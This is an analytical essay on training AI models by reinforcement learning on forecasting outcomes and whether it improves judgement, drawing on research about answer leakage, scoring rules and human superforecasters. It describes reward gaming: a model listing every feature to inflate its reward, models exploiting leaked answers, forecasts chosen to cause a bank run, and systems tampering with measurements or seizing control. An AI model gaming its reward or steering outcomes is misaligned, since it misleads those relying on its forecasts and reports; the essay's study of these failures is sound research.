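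The gap between AI scores on two current benchmarks might look like large-scale overfitting. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% on it by September. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 41.3%.

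The gap of more than 50 points shows that a nearly perfect score on one test isn't a general measure of ability. It doesn't show that developers have overfitted FrontierMath, because the two tests require different skills and have different standards for success. A client may reject a project for a single visible flaw, while a mathematics problem needs only the right final answer. Scores on the freelance projects have also risen fast, from a best of only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. To find overfitting, someone would have to give the same models new problems of the same type and difficulty, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did with GSM1k.

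Forecasting has an advantage here because a test can use questions about events that haven't happened yet. No model can have seen the answers, and there are new questions every season. Developers can still overfit by training repeatedly on the same past questions, as Turtel and colleagues found, but they can detect this by comparing the model's forecasts with new outcomes as they occur.

### The two gaps

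A reward can fail as a proxy for good judgement in two ways. A reward model may give a high score to a false or bad answer, or a score may be completely accurate about each answer but measure only part of what people want. Gao and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Their experiments measured the mismatch between a reward model and the judgements it learned from, but not the mismatch between those judgements and what people intend.

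Training on real outcomes removes the gap between a learned reward and the truth, except where answers leak or someone resolves a question wrongly. With a proper scoring rule and enough questions, there is no reason to expect forecast quality on new questions of the same kind to rise and then fall in the way Gao and colleagues found. This is a major advantage over training a model to please people or an AI judge.

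The gap between forecasting accuracy and judgement is unchanged, because outcomes still don't show whether the model chose an important question, balanced values sensibly or had good reasons for its forecast.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the last of these can matter. The researchers used programs that decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool the agent is trying to use and its level of authorisation. They showed a model with 4 billion parameters a decision and asked it to explain which features caused that decision. Because they knew all the programs' rules, they could calculate the true causes and score each explanation exactly, with 1 as a perfect score. They then trained copies of the model with different rewards.

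| What the reward checked | Quality of the reasons after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.731 |
| Whether the reasons were the true causes | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The same, but with one rule missing from the program | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| The same, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Only whether the model named the right decision | 0.714 |
| Whether the features named were enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

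Where there are two figures, the researchers trained the model twice. They found the reward for the right decision useless for telling good reasons from bad. When they compared pairs of explanations, the reward was higher for the worse one 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The model trained on this reward earned full marks almost immediately, but its reasons were about as good as before, although the results for the first two rewards show that it could have learned to give better ones.

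The last reward in the table did more damage, because the model learned to name almost every feature. A long enough list always contains the causes, so the reward rose to 0.940 while the quality of the reasons fell. In later runs with other models and software, the damage was less than half as large, and sometimes too small to distinguish from chance.

Forecasting is a less extreme case than rewarding only the right decision. In 137 of the 150 training steps in the run that rewarded only the right decision, all of the model's answers to the same question received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Forecasts of 20% and 35% receive different rewards, so training on forecasts still has some influence on the reasoning behind them.

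The equivalent curve for forecasting would have forecasting accuracy in place of the reward model's score and judgement in place of the gold score. Both might well rise at first, as the model becomes less overconfident. Accuracy might then keep rising without a matching rise in judgement, once the easiest remaining gains come from details of how people write and resolve questions. Nobody has published such a curve, so its shape is unknown. By the same logic as Moya and colleagues' proof, nobody could work it out from the forecasting record, however many questions the record contains.

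A developer could look for the peak by copying Yang and colleagues' method and testing the model's advice every 20 steps with a measure not used in training. The obvious measures are ratings from people or from a stronger AI judge. People and AI judges can both mistake appealing advice for good advice. But if the developer used the ratings only to choose among 30 saved versions of the model, and not to train it, the main danger would be regressional Goodhart, which inflates the chosen version's score without making the model worse.

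## How can prediction accuracy mislead or be gamed?

A model can get a good forecasting score without forecasting well, even though flattery can't change the outcomes it is scored on. It may see the answer in advance, face easy questions or get lucky. Its forecasts may even cause the events they predict, if people act on them. These problems make a model look better than it is in tests. When they occur in training, the model also learns habits that are no use to someone who wants advice.

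### Leaked answers

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers usually train and test models on questions that have already resolved, and try to hide everything published after some earlier date. Many rely on a search engine's date filter to do this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. With Google's filter, 71% of the questions returned at least one page containing major later information, and 41% returned a page that gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

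The pages revealed later information in several ways. A missile database from 2017, which the filter treated as old, listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea had a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal answers. A CNN timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which gave away the answer to a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

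El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with more than 70 clean pages, and 0.108 with about five leaky ones. If a model could search for such pages during training, finding the leaky ones would improve its reward almost seventy times as much as reading all the clean ones. It would learn to look for pages that reveal the answer, which don't exist for decisions about the real future.

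To prevent leaks, the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters searches by date, has a language model check each page for later information, limits its other tools to data from before the cut-off, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that discarding updated pages can also make a model look better than it is, because the original version of a page may have contained misleading news that would have hurt the forecast. The order of search results can also leak later information. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. A fixed archive of dated news, like the one the Tübingen group used,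 avoids most of these problems, and asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids all of them.

A model can sometimes infer the answer to a test question, without any search, from the fact that the question has already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher in 2025 builds a test from resolved questions. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can be in the test only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found flaws of this sort in at least 3.8% of one set of forecasting questions and at least 10% of another. Researchers can avoid the problem by including only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

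Questions that a program writes from news articles have a related flaw, because nobody would have thought to ask some of them beforehand. One collection included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that collection correctly.

Leaks can also harm training. The Tübingen group's forecaster got worse when it trained on uncleaned questions, many of which contained their own answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests it had learned shortcuts. A model that learns to copy a name from the question will fail when the name isn't there. Cleaning the questions dealt with this, but another leak was harder to fix. If an event happened well before the article that a question comes from, older articles in the prompt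 may already report it. The group checked its test questions for this but not its 52,000 training questions, because of the cost.

A model may also have read about an outcome during its original training. The usual check compares its scores on questions that resolved before and after its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that this comparison can't separate memorised outcomes from legitimate knowledge, because legitimate knowledge also becomes less useful for later questions. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training text ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, the same pattern the check treats as a sign of memorisation.

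Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a model with no such memory would have forecast 40% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the date when the training text ends, since error should rise gradually if there is no leakage, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. When they applied these methods to leading models, they found one sign of leakage at the cut-off, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

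### Easy and unrepresentative questions

Most forecasting questions come from websites where people forecast for fun or money, so they reflect those people's interests. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket concentrates on sport and cryptocurrency prices, and that such sites generally have too much American politics. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they tabulated came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates, such as whether the number of conflicts in a region would rise. A model could become very good at these without learning anything useful for advising someone about a job or an illness.

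A forecaster with no insight can also look excellent on a test. Suppose the questions are whether each of 100 government ministers will resign this year, and 10 do. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01)/100 = 0.09, where lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, lists published scores on ForecastBench of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. Saying 10% every time seems to beat both, although it doesn't show which ministers are more likely to resign. On questions where half the events happen, saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

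Mantic's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Thinking Machines reports them on a logarithmic scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The untrained model scored 38.6 and the trained one 45.8. A forecaster that read none of the questions could have scored 22.3, almost half as much as the trained model, by always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved Yes in the previous contest. Measured from that baseline, training raised the score by 44%, from 16.3 to 23.5. Some of that gain could still come from a general lowering of probabilities that were too high. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends comparing every model with the base rate, and comparing two models only on questions that both have answered. It makes these comparisons on 3,000 questions from Polymarket.

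Measuring calibration alone can favour the forecaster with less insight. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone better informed gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the favourites wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the better forecaster looks badly calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099.

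A model can also raise its score by copying market prices, as Good Judgment suspects some systems do. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on that price. This works in a test, but it makes no difference in training that compares each answer with the average of a group of the model's answers to the same question. The market's score is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. Trainers would have to hide the price or use questions that have no market.

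### Luck

A single outcome can reward bad reasoning. For example, someone who is certain that a die will land on six will sometimes be right. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a 2026 post by the developer who built the imitation internet, recommends making smaller updates as training goes on, so that lucky and unlucky ones average out. The post also warns against having a model write too many answers to each question, since a large set of answers may always include both 0% and 100%, one of which will get a perfect score. Asking when something will happen, instead of whether it will happen by a certain date, reduces this problem.

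Luck also makes it hard to tell which of two forecasters is better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events that each have a 50% chance, and a forecaster whose estimates are always 10 percentage points too high or too low. Over 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%.

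Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, but MacKay shows that it is enough to know how much the two forecasters disagree. Let δ be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between their forecasts. After N independent questions, chance makes the difference between their average Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

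N = (2.8 × δ / D)²

questions.

| True difference in Brier score | Forecasts typically 10 points apart | Forecasts typically 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 200 | about 800 |
| 0.01 | about 800 | about 3,100 |
| 0.005 | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 965 questions. Training improved the Brier score by about 0.02, which is easy to detect with that many questions. But the repeated runs with the log and Brier rewards differed by only 0.0011. Confirming a difference that small would take about 16,000 questions if those models' forecasts were typically 5 percentage points apart.

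These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The result of a presidential election affects hundreds of questions about the following year. If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions give as much information about a forecaster's average score as about 9 independent ones (100/(1 + 99 × 0.1)).

Correlated questions also allow a forecaster to gamble. Before a close election, an honest forecaster would allow for both results in every answer. A forecaster who wants to come first can instead answer every question as if one candidate will win, with about a 50% chance of a very high score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to win them all.

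The winner of a large forecasting contest may not be among the best forecasters, even if everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone around 100th in true accuracy, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while the less accurate entrants' errors varied, and a few happened to err in the right direction on most questions. When even the best entrants had typical errors of 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win than worse ones, though less so than one might expect. A developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer runs the same risk.

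Mistakes in the answer key add more systematic noise. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI system resolved by searching the web. Suppose 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, and a model correctly estimates that an event has a 0.1% chance. Such events will be marked Yes about 3.1% of the time, so the model would get its best expected score by predicting 3.1%. Training would teach it never to predict a probability below 3%, which would be a serious fault in a model that people consult about rare disasters.

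### Forecasts that change events

The standard theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption often fails for forecasts that people read.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 95%.

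| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 95% chance of a run would each be accurate once the newspaper had published them. The 95% forecast gets the better score because a panic makes the outcome more predictable, so a forecaster optimising only for its score would choose that forecast and cause the run.

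In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They distinguish a stable model, which fits the outcomes it causes, from an optimal one, which gets the best score when its effect on outcomes is taken into account. In the bank-run example, both self-consistent forecasts are stable, but only the 95% forecast is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be well calibrated on the outcomes it influences and still get the worst score of any model in its class.

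When outcomes change, developers commonly retrain the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In the bank-run example, it would settle on 10% if the first forecast was low and on 95% if it was high, and the developer couldn't tell from the data that another stable forecast existed.

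Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the best-scoring forecast usually isn't even accurate. In their version of the bank run, a forecast of p makes the chance of a run

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that the chance of a run matches the forecast once it is made. But a forecast of 100% has the best expected Brier score, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 90%. It raises the chance of a run to about 95%, and this added certainty improves the expected score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

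Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a trainer who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event can design a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as the trainer likes. Such a rule has to penalise errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. No proper scoring rule gives the same guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes.

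Training on past events avoids rewarding influence, because the model's answers cannot change what has already happened. The remedies that Oesterheld and colleagues favour similarly treat outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast to fit them, which leads to accurate forecasts without a preference for the more predictable future. The model could still settle on the panic forecast, but only because of where it happened to start. Hudson (2024) proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* that scoring several forecasters against each other can remove the incentive to steer a decision-maker towards predictable options. The danger is greatest for a system that keeps learning from forecasts that people have acted on.

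### Distant events

Developers can train a model on an outcome only once it is known, so training favours events that resolve soon. Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within 90 days, and almost all of FutureWorld's resolved within about a day. Developers can also use longer-range questions that have already resolved, but the forecast period can't start before the model's training text ends. Advice about careers or climate policy depends on forecasts over much longer periods.

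Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model that forecasts superbly up to a month ahead because its trainers could check those forecasts against events. For longer forecasts, they had a reward model grade the answers immediately, so the model learned to sound impressive. When someone asks in August about an election in November, it gives a polished but unreliable answer, even though it could do better.

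Arun proposes replacing the long forecast with a chain of short ones. In each forecast except the last, the model predicts its own forecast a month later. Only the last is about the election itself.

| Date | What the model forecasts | Example answer | What the trainer compares it with | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its September answer | 60% | 55% | 0.0025 |
| September 7 | Its October answer | 55% | 70% | 0.0225 |
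| October 7 | Whether the candidate will win | 70% | A win (100%) | 0.09 |

If the gaps are squared, the model does best by giving the average of the answers it expects to give next. If it thinks in August that a coming debate is equally likely to move its September answer to 80% or 40%, it should say 60%. The October answer has to match the real result, so the result indirectly constrains every earlier answer.

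The method closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a program learns from its own later estimates. The standard update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the current estimate and V(s′) is the estimate at the next step. The learning rate α sets the size of the update, r is any immediate reward, and γ is a discount on the future. In the election chain, r is 0 for the early steps and γ is 1. With α at 0.1, the September answer of 55% would move the August estimate from 60% to 59.5%. Temporal-difference learning is meant to improve a program's estimates, whereas Arun mainly wants honest long-range forecasts from a model that can already make them but cares only about rewards it will receive soon. If the model believes the explanation of how it will earn its rewards, the chain might work even before training.

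Arun lists several limits. The last step of the chain must use the real outcome, because otherwise the model could give any answer as long as its later answers agreed. The chain therefore can't be trusted to predict whether AI systems will seize control from their developers, since systems that did so might decide the reward. Poor measurements cause a similar problem. If developers ask the model which method will best detect AI systems with harmful goals, and judge the methods on artificial examples, the model is rewarded for naming the method that does best on those examples, even if that method misses real cases.

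The model's answers also mustn't affect the outcome much, and the model must believe that its trainers will keep their promise to score it. Arun warns against training another system to achieve good forecasts, because that system might learn to tamper with the measurements.

Biases can also build up along the chain. If each answer is 2 percentage points more optimistic than the model expects the next one to be, the first of 12 monthly answers will be 24 points too high. Training should reduce this, since every step exposes a small error that the trainer can penalise, but Arun describes no experiment that tests how well this works. Even with the chain, a ten-year question takes ten years to resolve, and until then the model can only learn to agree with its own later forecasts.

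## Are people who forecast well also good judges of other matters?

Psychologists have tested thousands of human forecasters over several years. Their results provide much better evidence that skill at prediction goes with good judgement in other matters than that training in prediction improves that judgement.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. By 2015 the tournament had drawn over a million predictions from more than 25,000 people (Schoemaker and Tetlock, *Superforecasting*, 2016).

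Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years of IARPA's forecasting tournament and made at least 30 predictions. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. IARPA wrote the 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. People chose which questions to answer and could change a forecast until the question closed. The project paid them the same amount however accurate they were.

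Lower Brier scores are better. The scores in these studies, like AlphaBet's, are twice as large for a yes-or-no question as under the usual formula. The project averaged them over every day that a forecast stood. A forecaster who gave every answer an equal probability would have scored 0.53, and participants averaged 0.30.

Luck alone can't explain who forecast well. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the other 174 questions, the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart. People who did well on one region, type of question or time span also tended to do well on others.

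The project also took the top 2% of first-year forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found no sign that the superforecasters' scores slipped back towards the average, as lucky scores would. In the first week of a question, superforecasters scored 0.25 and ordinary teams with training scored 0.40, where lower is better. Part of this lead must come from working with other excellent forecasters, because teamwork helped ordinary participants too. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

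### What accurate forecasters have in common

Mellers and colleagues (2015) compared forecasters' accuracy with their test results and how they worked. The signs in this table are flipped so that positive numbers mean better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
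| Intelligence tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (not significant) |

The project used a seven-item questionnaire to measure actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views. This trait had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy, so it accounts for only 1% of the differences in accuracy, even though it seems central to good judgement. Intelligence accounts for about 5%. Both figures would probably be higher in a more varied group, since the participants scored nearly as well as MIT students on one reasoning test.

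Updating has the strongest correlation with accuracy. However, it partly reflects persistence, which is a good habit in an adviser but isn't the same as insight. Scores were daily averages, so someone who revised a forecast after each piece of news did better than an equally perceptive person who forgot about the question. When Mellers and colleagues counted only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared and the other associations remained.

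### Superforecasters on other tests

The most direct evidence comes from *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which gave two surveys to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience.

One question was how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer and 80 of those test positive. About 950 of the other 9,900 also test positive, so the chance is 80/1,030, or about 8%. In another question, a patient had an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another, and there were two tests to choose from. The better test leads to the right treatment 90% of the time and the other 88%, but the worse one is more tempting because it is more likely to come back positive for the disease the doctor already suspects.

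| Task | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer after a positive mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Choosing useful evidence in a spying game | 41% | 36% | 32% |

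The figures are the shares of people who answered correctly. Superforecasters scored highest in every row, although the differences in the spying game were small enough to be due to chance. They also gave more distinct meanings to phrases such as "almost certain" and "almost impossible". A combined score from all the tasks correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other.

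This is evidence that forecasting skill goes with other kinds of good reasoning, but only over a narrow range. Most of the tasks are about probability, which forecasters use every day. Nobody had to advise a person, settle a dispute or notice a question missing from the survey. Most superforecasters also got the mammogram question wrong, and those who made mistakes on the probability problems were generally as far off as everyone else. This suggests that more superforecasters than other people knew a particular rule, and gives little sign that they had a better feel for probability in general.

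The groups also differed in more than forecasting skill. The superforecasters worked in elite teams, while the other forecasters had no training in probability and worked alone. Comparing top forecasters with students also makes a relationship look stronger than it would among ordinary people. Mellers and colleagues note that earlier studies, which mostly lacked such skilled participants, tended to find only weak links between accurate predictions and logical consistency. In their own surveys, the correlations between different kinds of judgement averaged 0.20.

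### Why a correlation doesn't show that training will help

Good forecasters may be good judges of other matters because both skills depend on the same general ability. Suppose forecasting skill is the sum of general ability and a knack for forecasting questions, and skill at giving advice is the sum of general ability and a knack for understanding people. If these three components are independent and vary equally, the two skills will have a correlation of 0.5. A course that improves general ability will improve both skills, while one that improves only the knack for forecasting questions won't change the advice people give. Because the correlation was 0.5 before either course, we can't use it to work out which of these effects forecasting practice has.

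A company could sensibly hire advisers for their forecasting records even if forecasting had taught them nothing, but it couldn't assume that forecasting practice would improve its existing advisers.

Only an experiment that trains some people and not others can settle the matter, and the Good Judgment Project ran one.

### An hour of training

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events have happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for common mistakes such as overconfidence. It changed over time but never took more than an hour. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report the results of all four years.

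| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are large gains from an hour of training. For comparison, reinforcement learning with the log score improved GPT-OSS-120b's Brier score by 11%, although on different questions. As well as improving calibration, the course made people better at telling likely events from unlikely ones in the first two years, according to Mellers and colleagues. Trained people also revised their forecasts more often, but the benefit remained after allowing for that. However, Chang and colleagues left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, so the groups they compared may have differed in more than the training.

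A year of forecasting experience improved accuracy much less than an hour of training did. In the second year, untrained people who had already forecast for a year had an average score of 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experienced group, because the project had moved its best first-year forecasters into the elite teams. Both trained and untrained people improved during each year, but Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from having taken part in an earlier year. Making forecasts for a year and seeing the scores is the closest human equivalent of reinforcement learning on outcomes.

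In the final year, trained forecasters could tick boxes when explaining a forecast to show which of the course's principles they had used. Comparing the event with similar past events was the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy. Lessons about politics, such as knowing the powerful people and what they want, had no clear benefit. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because looking up how often similar things happen is useful far beyond politics, for example when someone planning to open a restaurant checks how many similar restaurants survive.

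But nobody checked whether the trained forecasters asked such questions anywhere else. Chang and colleagues report forecasting accuracy and nothing about decisions at work, advice to friends or how people handled their money. They say the course's only aim was to win the tournament. The course improved forecasts on a wide range of political and economic questions for months afterwards, but its effect on other kinds of judgement is unknown.

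### What practice at one skill does for others

Research on learning gives reason to doubt that the effect would reach far. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as geometry and calculus, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as chess and mathematics. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed an old theory that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. It predicts that near transfer will be common and far transfer rare.

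Chess is a good test because strong players are, on average, more intelligent than other people, and many schools have hoped that chess lessons would improve children's mathematics. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working memory training, which is practice at holding information in mind while using it. On average, the children who received the training did somewhat better on tests of thinking and schoolwork, but the benefit was smaller in better-designed studies.

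The most important feature of the design in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* was an active control group, which spends the same time on a different new activity. Without one, researchers can't tell whether children improved because of the chess or because they enjoyed the attention or expected to do better. In one experiment with 233 children, some had 25 hours of chess lessons, others learned draughts, and the rest had only their normal lessons. The three groups did about equally well on mathematics problems afterwards. Gobet and Sala (2022) reviewed this area of research in *Cognitive Training* and found that far transfer from working memory training, video games and music was close to zero in comparisons with active control groups. Few chess studies have such a group, but those that do also suggest no far transfer.

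Chess skill is correlated with intelligence, but chess lessons don't seem to raise intelligence. The same could easily be true of forecasting. But chess has little in common with a decision about changing jobs, while evidence, uncertainty and other people's behaviour matter in both forecasting and advice. According to the common-elements theory, forecasting practice should help with the parts of advice that resemble forecasting.

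The results of one course in avoiding bias fit this prediction well. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found that a single training session, using a computer game or a video, could substantially reduce several common biases in laboratory tests, and that the effects were still present two months later. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) then tested whether such training affects a decision when nothing reminds people of the training.

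Researchers trained 290 graduate students in three professional programmes to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also had to solve a business case about whether a racing team should compete, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Some happened to be scheduled for training before the case and others after it, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Students who trained first were 19% less likely to choose to race, which was the worse option and the one that confirmation bias favours. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11, and that trained students wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing.

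This is the best human evidence that training in one setting improves decisions in another, but it comes from a single study of one decision. Students were trained earlier or later according to their ordinary timetables, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The setting was new to the students, but the mistake was exactly the one they had learned to avoid. The result therefore supports teaching people to avoid a particular error. It is much weaker evidence that practice at forecasting would improve a decision that depends on something else.

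### Being rational and being reasonable

Even if the skills in these studies transferred perfectly, they would cover only part of what people mean by good judgement. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary people use two standards. They call people rational if they pursue a goal efficiently and apply the same abstract rules everywhere, and reasonable if they also pay attention to the particular situation, to fairness and to what other people can expect.

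The rational and reasonable standards can recommend different choices. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. The rational choice for a player who cares only about money is to keep it all, while a reasonable person would share. Grossmann and colleagues found such differences in several economic games, whose participants included North Americans, Pakistani bankers and Pakistani street merchants. They also found the contrast in the language of news, soap operas and court opinions.

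The Brier score and nearly all the tests that superforecasters took measure rationality. A good forecaster might predict very accurately how angry the stranger will be at getting nothing, but no study of the Good Judgment Project described here tested judgement about whether the player should care. This is a large gap in the evidence, because people who want advice about a family quarrel or a dismissal at work often want someone reasonable.

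### From people to language models

The human results can't simply be carried over to models, because models get far more practice. Participants in Mellers and colleagues' 2015 study attempted an average of 121 questions over two years, while OpenForecaster8B generated about two million answers during training. A method that teaches people almost nothing in a year might still teach a model a great deal, so the weak effect of experience on human forecasters is only slight evidence against forecasting training.

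The project's course also differed from reinforcement learning on outcomes because it explained its principles in words. A person who understands why base rates matter can decide to use them when opening a restaurant. A model trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes is never given a principle, so it may learn only a habit that suits questions from news articles. The closest equivalent of the human course would be written instructions or worked examples, so the course's good results are weak support for rewarding outcomes alone.

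The correlation between forecasting skill and other judgement is the hardest result to apply to AI models. It comes from people who became good forecasters mostly through abilities they already had and used for everything else. A good Brier score is a reasonable sign of good judgement in such people, but a weaker one in a model trained to improve that score.

The lesson about control groups does apply directly to models. In the missing experiment on forecasting training, the version trained on known facts would serve as the control, as the children who learned draughts did.

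## Do accurate forecasts lead to good advice and decisions?

A person who could predict the result of every option open to them would seem to need little other advice. Decision theorists express this idea with expected value. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible result, multiplied by its probability if the person takes that option, and added up:

expected value = Σ (probability of the result if the person takes the option) × (value of the result).

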